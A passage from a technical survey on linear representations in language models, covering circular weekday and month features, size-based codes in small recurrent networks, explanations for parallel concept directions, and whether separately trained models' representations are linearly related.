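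"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" calls a feature of several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own coordinate, are an example of parts that are never active together. A circle cannot be split in either way, because one coordinate always restricts the other. Real data only roughly satisfy these definitions, so the paper scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how irreducible they were, and the group for days of the week ranked ninth.

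To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, the two models answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this moved the output towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

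If the seven days of the week lie at equal angles on a circle, some versions of the hypothesis fail. A straight line can separate any one day from the rest, so a linear probe can pick out Monday. No linear probe in the same plane can pick out the group Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because those days aren't next to each other on the circle. The steps between successive days aren't parallel, since each is turned by about 51° from the one before. The vector that takes Monday to Tuesday would move Thursday outside the circle and slightly back towards Wednesday. But a single matrix, a rotation by about 51°, takes every day to the next. Relational linearity allows any matrix, so it covers "the day after", which a single added vector can't represent.

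The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but it is compatible with the claim that features occupy linear subspaces. Engels and colleagues, whose paper was first called *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, now explain in a footnote that the features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Yao and colleagues add that invertible linear maps preserve planes as well as lines, so a planar feature is as independent of coordinates as a direction.

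The broader claim needs a limit on the number of dimensions, because the whole representation space is also a linear subspace and contains every feature. Linear readability is also easy to achieve without such a limit, since a linear probe can split seven points in general position into any two groups once there are six or more dimensions. The finding is interesting because the days fit in two dimensions and in the right order.

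Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and two other models and found seven separate states. In an early layer, they moved the activation at a constant speed along a smooth curve through the days' average vectors. The output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The regions where it changed little extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like spokes. The change was smoother when they intervened in a late layer.

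They found the same small shifts with the time of day, of at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. But irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane. Moving along the circle hardly affected the hour the model predicted for a train, but moving along the part of the early–late difference that lies outside the circle changed it by one or two hours. Neither prompts that were ambiguous between two days nor natural text produced points in the gaps between days. On this evidence, the circular arrangement is real, but the model's later layers don't seem to use the points between the days.

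Marconato and colleagues leave open whether circles must appear in all models with the same predictions. For final-layer context vectors that satisfy the diversity condition, an invertible linear map would turn a circle into an ellipse and keep the days in order. The circles that matter for calendar arithmetic are in earlier layers, which the theorems don't cover.

### Codes that use size instead of direction

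A number such as 472 stores three digits in one coordinate. Subtracting 20 changes a middle digit of 7 to 5, whatever the other digits are, so we can control the digit by addition. But no cut-off separates the numbers with a middle digit of 7 from those with a 5, because the middle digit alternates between 5 and 7 in the sequence 150, 170, 250, 270.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a similar code in small neural networks. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. They then tried to change one stored token by editing the final state in three ways. The first assumed that each position has its own linear subspace, and the second assumed a subspace for each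 pair of neighbouring tokens. The third added the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled by an amount that depended on the position. The table gives the proportion of successful edits for each size of state vector.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
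| Scaled difference | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they had stored the tokens. They used the same directions for different tokens but at different sizes, which Csordás and colleagues compare to the layers of an onion. The theorems about next-token predictors don't rule out such a code, because the state has to hold tokens that matter only for later predictions.

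Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to a strong form of the hypothesis, on which networks learn only linear encodings. The result is compatible with the weak form, that some concepts have linear encodings, and the larger networks did use separate subspaces. It also doesn't show that large language models use onion codes, since these were small recurrent networks trained on random sequences. A researcher who looked only for separate subspaces in the smallest networks would have found nothing. Even there, one of the three versions holds approximately, because adding a vector of the right size changed the stored token more than four times out of five.

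## Why concept directions arise

The theorems of Marconato and colleagues do not explain why trained models have so many parallel differences. Researchers have looked for the cause in gradient descent, the statistics of text and the linear output layer.

### Gradient descent and impossible words

Jiang and colleagues derive concept directions from their model of text, in which a context determines the values of some yes-or-no concepts and each full combination of concept values has its own token. The context and token vectors are free entries in two lookup tables, so no network architecture restricts their values.

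The simpler of their two arguments uses log-odds. Suppose gender is independent of royalty, and the log-odds of male over female are κ after every text x that leaves gender open. Then

f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = κ = f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)).

The two differences are equal within the space that these context vectors span, by the reasoning behind Marconato and colleagues' Lemma 8 with the constant β = 1.

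Independent concepts have such constant log-odds only where both words of a pair are possible, though Jiang and colleagues claim they always do. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", their model of text gives "man" and "woman" zero probability, so the ratio between them is undefined. The theorem still requires the network to keep the two words' log-odds at κ. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that most concepts in real text aren't independent, so they add an argument about training.

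Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. In this model of text, "queen" has zero probability when the context establishes that the gender is male. A softmax probability can approach zero but never reach it, so the loss keeps falling as the log-odds of "king" over "queen" grow, and the vectors keep growing too.

Suppose the context vector is (2, 1) when the text establishes the gender as male and (−1, 1) when it establishes it as female, and training changes only the token vectors. The difference v = g(king) − g(queen) must have a large positive inner product with (2, 1) and a large negative one with (−1, 1). Many directions give the right signs. For example, (1, 0) gives 2 and −1, while (2, −1) gives 3 and −3. For a fixed vector length, the direction (2, −1) maximizes the smaller of the two margins. Soudry and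 colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a loss of this kind converges to this maximum-margin direction. Training fits g(man) − g(woman) to the same two context vectors, so its direction also converges to (2, −1). The argument doesn't depend on how common the words are, or on whether gender is independent of royalty.

The two differences become parallel only because their growth eventually outweighs their random starting values. Suppose they have the same component of length r along (2, −1), and starting values of 1 and −1 in a third coordinate where both context vectors are zero. Their cosine is (r² − 1)/(r² + 1), which is 0.60 when r is 2 and 0.98 when r is 10. Under this loss, r grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the differences are slow to become fully aligned.

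Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the context and token vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length, and training changes both kinds, the difference between the two context vectors becomes parallel to the token differences. Gradient descent may therefore explain why ordinary cosine similarity is often informative even though the training objective doesn't determine it.

These theorems cover only contexts that determine one concept and nothing else, which are a small part of next-token prediction. To study all the contexts together, Jiang and colleagues simulated sources with three to seven concepts. They drew the dependencies among the concepts at random, so the log-odds were not guaranteed to match, and trained vectors with as many coordinates as concepts. The average cosine between steps for the same concept was at least 0.97 among token vectors, among context vectors and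 between the two.

They then tested whether context and token vectors align in LLaMA-2 7B. They averaged the difference between the context vectors for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, and compared it with the directions of the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues. This average difference was closest to the directions for related language pairs, though the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations. Because the test measured alignment in an already trained model, it couldn't identify gradient descent as the cause.

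### How much linearity the model assumes

Jiang and colleagues' model of text places tokens at the corners of a cube, so king and queen differ in the same variable as man and woman by definition. They then argue that the cube's edges for the same variable become parallel in the representation space, even though the lookup tables could have put the corners anywhere.

The choice of contexts also determines which concepts get directions. Consider the nouns "actor", "actress", "actors" and "actresses", and a grue-like concept called gumber, the product of gender and number when each is coded as ±1. The model includes contexts that show the noun is plural but leave its gender open, which rule out "actor" and "actress". It has no context that rules out only "actor" and "actresses", the two nouns with a gumber of −1. If contexts settled gumber separately and never number, the same argument would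 give a direction to gumber and not to number. The choice of contexts therefore builds in an answer to Goodman's puzzle, since the concepts that get directions are the ones that contexts settle separately.

### Alignment that stops short

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) doubt that training generally ends with parallel steps between representations. They measure alignment by the cosine between the steps for one concept at two values of another, such as the step from actress to actor and the step from actresses to actors. In a convolutional network trained on images of coloured shapes, alignment didn't rise steadily and levelled off well below 1.

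They solved a simpler case exactly, a network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a squared-error loss. In that setting, only variation of the gumber kind lowers the alignment. If the vectors have a gender coordinate of size 1 and a gumber coordinate of size 0.5, the steps from female to male are (2, −1) for singular nouns and (2, 1) for plural ones, with a cosine of 0.6. Write ν for the squared size of the gumber part divided by that of the gender part, here 0.25. The cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), and training ends with

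ν = √(ν_inputs × ν_targets).

If the targets have no gumber part, as with ordinary class labels, the alignment reaches 1 regardless of the inputs. In next-token prediction, each target is one token from many possible tokens, so Yang and colleagues expect the targets to have a gumber part that isn't negligible. If the gumber part is 0.25 for the inputs and 0.01 for the targets, for example, ν ends at 0.05 and the cosine at 0.90.

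They also show that a network with very small initial weights can come close to perfect alignment and stay there for a very long time before the alignment declines to its final value. A model that looks perfectly aligned when training stops may therefore not have reached its final alignment. The solution uses a different loss from language models, so it doesn't refute the maximum-margin argument, but it casts doubt on whether the limit in that argument, which depends on probabilities of exactly zero, describes models trained for a finite time on noisy text.

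### Word vectors from co-occurrence

An older line of work explains concept directions by the statistics of text. It began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and learn from how often words appear near each other. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, w′) = log [p(w, w′) / (p(w) p(w′))].

Two words that appear together four times as often as chance would predict have a PMI of log 4, or about 1.39.

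Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, derived a link between PMI and word vectors from a model in which a topic vector c drifts slowly as the text goes on. The probability of word w is proportional to exp(c·v_w), which is the softmax formula with the topic in place of the context vector. They assume that the word vectors point evenly in all directions, so the softmax denominator is close to a constant Z for nearly every topic. Averaging over topics in d dimensions then gives

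log p(w) ≈ |v_w|²/2d − log Z and log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|²/2d − 2 log Z.

Subtracting the log-probabilities of the two words from that of the pair leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′/d.

For any third word z, the inner product of king minus queen with the vector for z is therefore about d times log [p(z | king)/p(z | queen)]. If this ratio equals p(z | man)/p(z | woman) for every z, then king minus queen and man minus woman must have the same component in the span of the word vectors. The reasoning is the same as for next-token log-odds, with neighbouring words in place of contexts. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions for an analogy to hold when the word vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics perfectly. One is that PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) must be the same for every pair in the analogy.

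Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object to the assumption that word vectors point evenly in all directions. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The assumption would make the leading eigenvalues of the PMI matrix equal, whereas the measured ones vary widely. Korchinski and colleagues assume instead that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. For two attributes, gender and number, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence could be

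(1 + s₁a₁b₁)(1 + s₂a₂b₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the attributes of one word, b₁ and b₂ those of the other, all equal to 1 or −1, and s₁ and s₂ measure the strength of each attribute. Multiplying out produces the term s₁s₂(a₁a₂)(b₁b₂), and a₁a₂ is gumber. Word vectors built from this ratio therefore acquire a gumber coordinate once they have enough dimensions, and the steps for gender stop being parallel. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and removes the gumber term, so word vectors built from PMI have exactly parallel steps.

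On Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithm solved analogies such as hand to hands and rat to rats more accurately than vectors built from the ratio. But the explanation depends largely on the assumption that attributes act independently, just as Jiang and colleagues' explanation depended on independent concepts. If royalty changed how strongly gender affects the surrounding words, the logarithm would keep a product term too.

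### Why the months form a circle

The months need a different model because their order isn't a set of yes-or-no attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026) start from the observation that how strongly two months co-occur depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February are associated about as strongly as November and December. They build word vectors from a matrix that closely approximates PMI, using as coordinates the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

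Number the months from 0 to 11, and let C(n) be the matrix entry for two months n apart, counting the shorter way round the year. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is the row above shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. Now multiply the matrix by a wave with k cycles a year, whose value in month m is cos(30°km). The months n places before and after m together contribute

C(n) [cos(30°k(m − n)) + cos(30°k(m + n))] = 2 C(n) cos(30°kn) cos(30°km).

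The last factor is the wave's own value in month m, and the others are the same for every month. The matrix therefore returns the same wave multiplied by

λₖ = C(0) + 2 Σ C(n) cos(30°kn) + C(6) cos(180°k), where n runs from 1 to 5.

The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ, as is the corresponding sine wave for k from 1 to 5. The entries in this table are invented, and the eigenvalues follow from them.

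| n | Entry for months n apart | Eigenvalue for n cycles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The wave with zero cycles has the same value for every month, so it shifts all twelve vectors together and doesn't affect their arrangement. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the cosine and sine with one cycle a year. On these two waves, month m has the coordinates 0.57 cos(30°m) and 0.57 sin(30°m). The twelve months therefore lie evenly around a circle, with January at (0.57, 0), April at (0, 0.57) and July at (−0.57, 0).

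Symmetry guarantees waves but doesn't determine their order. The slowest wave comes first here because the entries shrink with distance. If months co-occurred mostly with the month half a year away, the wave with two cycles a year could come first and put January and July at the same point.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among pairs of months. The positions predicted from the waves with one and two cycles matched the actual word vectors with an average cosine of 0.96. Shuffling the months lowered the average to 0.35. The paper also extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, co-occurrence among the 24 major and minor chords changes little under transposition and inversion, and the predicted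 arrangement matched the chord vectors with an average cosine of 0.98.

Karkada and colleagues found the same circle of months inside Gemma 2 2B, a language model. For historical years, which don't wrap around, their theory predicts an open curve. The word vectors followed this curve except for kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so much text about those years that how often two years appear together no longer depends only on the interval between them, which breaks the symmetry behind the prediction.

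### Overwriting the month pairs

If the circle came only from months co-occurring with each other, erasing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the procedure in their appendix edited the matrix instead of the text. They set the matrix entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for unrelated words, and built new vectors from the result. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

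They attribute the circulant pattern in the months' co-occurrences to a latent variable, the time of year. "Ski" is more common in texts about winter and "beach" in texts about summer. Suppose each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is p(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are independent once the time of year is known, then after averaging over t, the co-occurrence of two words relative to their overall frequencies depends only on the interval between their peaks. The circulant pattern then extends to all seasonal words, including the months.

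Suppose there are 1,200 seasonal words whose use peaks at evenly spaced times of the year, and the matrix entry for each pair is 0.2 times the cosine of the angle between their peaks on a yearly circle. The wave with one cycle a year has an eigenvalue of 1,200 × 0.1 = 120, while the block containing only the twelve months has an eigenvalue of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. Overwriting that block is a small change compared with 120, so it barely alters the wave, and the months keep their positions because of their associations with words like "ski" and "beach". Vectors with relatively few dimensions keep the patterns that many words share and drop those confined to a few entries.

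A further test supports this account. When Karkada and colleagues reduced the matrix to the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again leaving out the month pairs, the circle reappeared. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order.

These experiments establish a cause for word embeddings, which learn from nothing except the matrix, but Karkada and colleagues didn't retrain a language model on altered text. Unlike fixed word embeddings, language models can also change a word's vector to suit its context. "May" is out of place on the circle because it is also a verb. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. When they wrote "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its proper position from layer to layer. Pairwise statistics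 for "May" can't explain that movement, because they are the same in both cases.

For larger models, the evidence about training data is mostly correlational. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied factual relations such as country to capital. At every stage of training, the relations had stronger linear representations when their subjects and objects appeared together more often in the training data. Linearity also correlated with accuracy on the relation, so frequency might increase linearity by helping a model learn the facts, rather than by directly shaping the geometry of their representations.

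### What the output layer explains about earlier layers

A language model's output layer can only take inner products. If the log-odds of "et" over "the" depend on how likely the text is to be French, a linear probe can read those log-odds from the final context vector, however the network detected the language. This explains why properties with a large effect on the next token are linearly readable at the end of the network. It doesn't explain why differences such as king minus queen and man minus woman are parallel, because the output layer would work equally well if they pointed in unrelated directions.

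The output layer places no such requirement on the middle layers, because later layers can convert a nonlinear code into a linear one. For example, no linear probe can recover gumber from a layer that stores only gender and number. But gumber equals |gender + number| − 1, so a later layer with two ordinary artificial neurons can compute it and store it in its own coordinate. A network could keep any concept in a nonlinear code until just before the last layer.

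Two features of transformers, the networks behind current language models, favour linear codes in the layers before the output layer. First, each layer adds its result to a running vector, called the residual stream, which the output layer eventually reads. Anything a middle layer adds for the output layer to use directly must be in linear form. Second, later layers begin by multiplying the running vector by matrices, so they can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step. These features make linear codes convenient but not necessary, and networks also use other codes, such as the weekday circles and the size-based codes in small recurrent networks.

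Yang and colleagues give a more specific account of parallel steps in middle layers. If all layers of a deep network without nonlinearities grow together, the ratio ν changes by the same factor at each hidden layer. For example, the steps might be perpendicular in the inputs (ν = 1) and nearly parallel in the targets (ν = 0.01) of a network with three hidden layers.

| Stage | ν | Cosine between the steps |
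|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden layer 1 | 0.316 | 0.52 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 0.100 | 0.82 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 0.032 | 0.94 |
| Targets | 0.01 | 0.98 |

On this account, the middle layers are partly aligned because each one performs part of the transformation from inputs to targets. The image model DINOv3 showed a similar rise through its layers. But a linear network can't make anything linearly readable that wasn't already linearly readable from its input, so the result for linear networks concerns only parallelism.

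Nonlinearities tend to weaken alignment. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common types of nonlinearity in very wide networks, alignment is never stronger after the nonlinearity than before it. They also tested 18 concepts, such as English to Spanish, in the language model Gemma 4 E2B. When they switched off the nonlinearity in the block just before the final vectors, alignment rose for all 18. Linear probes transferred to new examples at least as well as before for 17 of them, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. Architecture therefore can't fully explain concept directions, since one standard part of it weakens them.

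### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations are mostly compatible. All of them rely on an inner product, which reproduces PMI in word embeddings and log-odds in language models. The statistics of the text determine which log-odds are proportional, and the inner product makes the corresponding vector differences parallel. Gradient descent then selects one of the sets of vectors that predict equally well.

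The circle of months depends on all of these conditions. Many word-embedding methods learn one vector for a word and another for its role as a neighbour of other words. As Karkada and colleagues note, the matrix then determines the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, so an ellipse would fit as well as a circle. They get a circle by assuming starting weights that keep the two sets of vectors balanced throughout training.

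Experiments can separate the causes by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Yang and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights in small image networks trained on the same data, and found that larger weights lowered the highest alignment the networks reached. The statistics of the data and the form of the output layer can't explain that difference.

The maximum-margin argument depends on some words being impossible in certain contexts, so one test would be to make those words unlikely instead. The simulations by Jiang and colleagues could be rerun with "queen" following a male context one time in twenty. The best log-odds would then be log 19, or about 2.94, so training would not push the vectors to grow without limit. If concepts with unmatched log-odds still had parallel steps, something other than the bias towards the maximum margin would have to be the cause.

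Researchers could decisively test the corpus account by training language models on edited text. If the account carries over from word embeddings, the circle of months should remain even after they remove every sentence that names two months. It should lose its order if they also break the link between each month and its seasonal words, for instance by replacing every mention of a month with a randomly chosen one. To test the role of the output layer, researchers could replace it with a small nonlinear network and train from scratch. The final vectors would then no longer have to be linearly readable, and any linear codes remaining in the middle layers would need another explanation.

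## From exact theorems to finitely trained models

The theorems about pairs of models assume that both make exactly the same predictions, and the theorems about recovering concepts assume that a model matches the source of the text exactly. Trained models meet neither requirement. Separate training runs start from different random weights, learn from a limited sample of text and stop before the loss reaches its minimum, so their predictions always differ a little. The theorems are therefore useful in practice only if small differences in prediction imply small differences in the vectors.

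### Six idealisations

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Unlimited data | Each model fits the accidents of its own sample, so models trained on different samples predict differently |
| A global optimum | Two runs can stop at different solutions, with different predictions |
| Enough capacity | Several best approximations can tie, with different vectors |
| Equal predictions after every text | The linear relation holds only for texts on which the models agree |
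| A shared vocabulary | The models have no common list of log-odds to compare |
| A distribution that softmax can express | The loss may have no minimum, which leaves no optimum to identify |

If two models make the same predictions on ordinary English but different ones on strings of random characters, a single matrix still relates their vectors for English. Nelson and colleagues therefore state the theorem for all texts outside a set of probability zero. But a direction in one model that matches a direction in the other on ordinary text may not match it on unusual prompts.

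A lack of capacity is more serious, because human text is probably too varied for a model of any practical width to fit exactly. The theorem then requires the best approximation to be unique. Nelson and colleagues show that the best context vector for each text is unique once the token vectors are fixed, but training chooses the token vectors too. Suppose the next word is always "actor", "actress", "actors" or "actresses", and the text indicates a gender and a number, with each indication independently right nine times in ten. A model of width 1 can use its only coordinate for gender or for number. If all four combinations are equally common, both choices give a loss of 1.018 nats, and no linear map relates the two sets of context vectors. Whether or not either choice is optimal, the best model of width 1 can't be unique, because swapping gender and number, or reversing one of them, gives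 an equally good model with different context vectors.

The last assumption fails because softmax gives every string a positive probability. Some strings never occur in real text, and nearly all are missing from a finite training set. Almost every long passage in that set occurs once, followed by one token. The lowest possible loss would require giving that token a probability of 1, which softmax never reaches. Nelson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that any token can follow almost any text. Without that assumption, there may be no model that minimises the loss. Their definition of identifiability compares only models that do, so it would then hold trivially and imply nothing about trained models.

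### Nearly equal predictions with unrelated vectors

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two models' predictions are. It is the extra log-loss that one model incurs, on average, when it predicts text drawn from the other. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map relates their context vectors.

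Their construction uses four words in two dimensions. In the first model, the token vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "boat" have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. A text that should be followed by "car" has a context vector of length 1, pointing 30° north of west. The second model swaps the vectors for "car" and "boat", so "car" now points south. It also rotates the context vector by 90°, so it stays 30° from "car". Texts that should be followed by "dog" keep their old vectors.

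No linear map can describe this change. If two "dog" texts have context vectors in different directions, a linear map that leaves both vectors unchanged must leave every vector in the plane unchanged, including those of the "car" texts.

The two models give "car" the same probability and differ only in the probabilities they give the other words. The second most likely word is "dog" in the first model and "boat" in the second. When ρ is 3, the KL divergence for this text is 0.97. When ρ is 30, the second most likely word has a probability of about 0.00002, and the divergence falls to 0.0007, yet the log-odds of "dog" over "boat" are 30 in the first model and −41 in the second. KL divergence weights each disagreement by the probability of the word, so words that are very unlikely in both models contribute almost nothing to it. The proof of the exact theorem gives the log-odds of those words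 full weight.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair of models. As they lengthened the token vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of context vectors, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates them, never rose above 0.001.

A corollary is that if every text in the training data has only one continuation, two models can both bring their loss arbitrarily close to zero while their context vectors remain far from linearly related. Most long passages in a training set have only one continuation, so a low loss on them doesn't guarantee that the vectors are close to linearly related. The corollary doesn't cover short, common passages, whose many continuations constrain more of the log-odds.

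These results show that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To look for pairs that training does produce, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The images of each class formed a cluster. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, so models that perform about equally well can have different representations. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which is too large for them to be an example of the theorem. Ten classes are also unusually crowded in two dimensions, and language models have hundreds or thousands.

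### A distance that counts unlikely tokens

To obtain a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between predictions, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each token y, they divide log p(y | x) by the standard deviation, across texts, of the log-odds of y against the reference token y0. They do the same for the second model, subtract, and take the standard deviation of the difference across texts. They repeat the calculation with log p(y0 | x) in the numerator, and then with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged. The distance is the largest of these values, apart from some terms with a tiny weight that ensure it is zero only when the predictions are equal. Since it doesn't weight tokens by their probability, it stayed near 1.32 throughout the simulation in which the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

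Their main theorem states that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2dε, where d is the width and dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.00065 for the smallest GPT-2, whose width is 768. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and in their experiments dissimilarity grew more slowly than the bound. The theorem also needs conditions beyond diversity, including one that excludes models in which two tokens have the same probability after every text.

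Nielsen and colleagues also trained 20 networks of each size to sort points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. As the hidden layers widened from 16 to 256 units, the distance between retrained networks fell and varied less, and their representations became more similar. Wide networks may therefore tend to avoid the bad cases in the theorem, although all of these networks had two-dimensional representations.

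### How small errors in log-odds grow

The guarantee compares Lᵀf(x) with L′ᵀf′(x), not the context vectors f(x) and f′(x) themselves. The columns of L and L′ are differences between token vectors, so these products are lists of log-odds. Recovering f(x) requires multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ, which magnifies errors if the columns of L are nearly linearly dependent.

Suppose two models have the same token vectors, and the vectors for tokens y1 and y2 differ from the vector for y0 by (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). A context vector (u, v) then gives y1 and y2 log-odds of u and u + 0.01v relative to y0.

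| | Log-odds of y1 | Log-odds of y2 | Context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 2.01 | (2, 1) |
| Second model | 2 | 2.02 | (2, 2) |

The models differ by only 0.01 in one log-odds, a KL divergence of about 0.00001 nats, yet the second coordinate of the context vector has doubled. The error in the context vector is 100 times the error in the log-odds. It would be about 141 times as large if the two log-odds were off by equal amounts in opposite directions. With token differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the error would not have grown.

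This matters more when the second coordinate varies less from text to text. An error of 1 is negligible if the coordinate ranges over several hundred, but if it ranges only from −1 to 1, its entire effect on the log-odds is about as large as the disagreement between the models. A probe could then read a concept from that coordinate in one model while no linear probe finds it in the other. Rescaling the coordinate doesn't help, because it changes the signal and the error by the same factor.

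Real vocabularies contain far more than d + 1 tokens, so a researcher can look for a set whose differences are further from linear dependence. This works only if some tokens differ substantially along the weak direction. If none do, the predictions hardly constrain that direction, even though the diversity condition holds.

### Middle layers and near-identifiability

Researchers who look for concepts usually work with intermediate layers, which the exact theorems don't cover. The 2023 review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* suggested extending identifiability results to these layers. Nelson and colleagues have since proved a result of this kind with a weaker conclusion. They call a representation statistically ε-nearly identifiable if, for any two models that minimise the loss, some transformation of a stated kind brings one model's vectors within a distance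 ε of the other's for practically every input.

Split a network into the layers up to the chosen one and the layers after it. Suppose that all optimal models have the same outputs, and that the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The theorem states that the vectors at the chosen layer are then nearly identifiable up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with

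ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model.

The proof connects the middle layers of two optimal models through their shared outputs. Running the later layers of one model forwards and then those of the other backwards turns the first model's middle-layer vectors into the second's. If both steps nearly preserve distances, their combination does too, so it is close to a rigid motion. When L is zero, the two sets of vectors match exactly up to a rigid motion. The bound on the error rises steeply as L increases from zero because it contains a square root. It is 0.14 times the constants at L = 0.01 and 0.46 times the constants at L = 0.1.

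Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test, but point out that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. In a language model, however, it is useful for later layers to discard information. After the two prompts for "OK" followed by a French or an English story, the middle-layer vectors may be far apart while the final ones almost coincide. In that case, the later layers shrink a large distance almost to zero, which is incompatible with a small L.

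The theory predicted the behaviour of simple networks. Nelson and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to train pairs of autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. When they made the decoder distort distances less, the two autoencoders in a pair agreed more closely.

They also compared two versions of the language model Pythia-160M trained with different seeds. The table gives the average distance between matched vectors as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space.

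| Transformation fitted between the two models | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reordering of coordinates | 0.219 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.202 |
| Rigid motion with rescaling | 0.150 |
| Any linear map | 0.131 |

The linear alignment, which Nelson and colleagues call excellent, looks less impressive beside that of a pair of masked autoencoders, image models that learn by filling in hidden patches. That pair had a linear error of only 0.036. Independent component analysis, which uses no information about which vectors correspond, achieved about a quarter of the improvement that the best rigid motion did.

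In near-identifiability, the error ε describes how far apart two exact minimisers can be, so it doesn't cover imperfect training. Nelson and colleagues leave finite samples and imperfect optimisation to future work. Such work needs a quantity like the one Cai and Shi define for models that fill in hidden parts of a sequence: the largest error possible in the learned distribution when the loss is within a given amount of its minimum. A similar quantity for context vectors would have to exclude or penalise pairs of models like those of Nielsen and colleagues, whose vectors stay dissimilar however small the KL divergence becomes.

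### Do separately trained models converge?

The theorems do not establish how similar trained models are in practice. Besides comparing GPT-2 models, Roeder and colleagues reported that representations came closer to being linearly related as models and datasets grew. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images.

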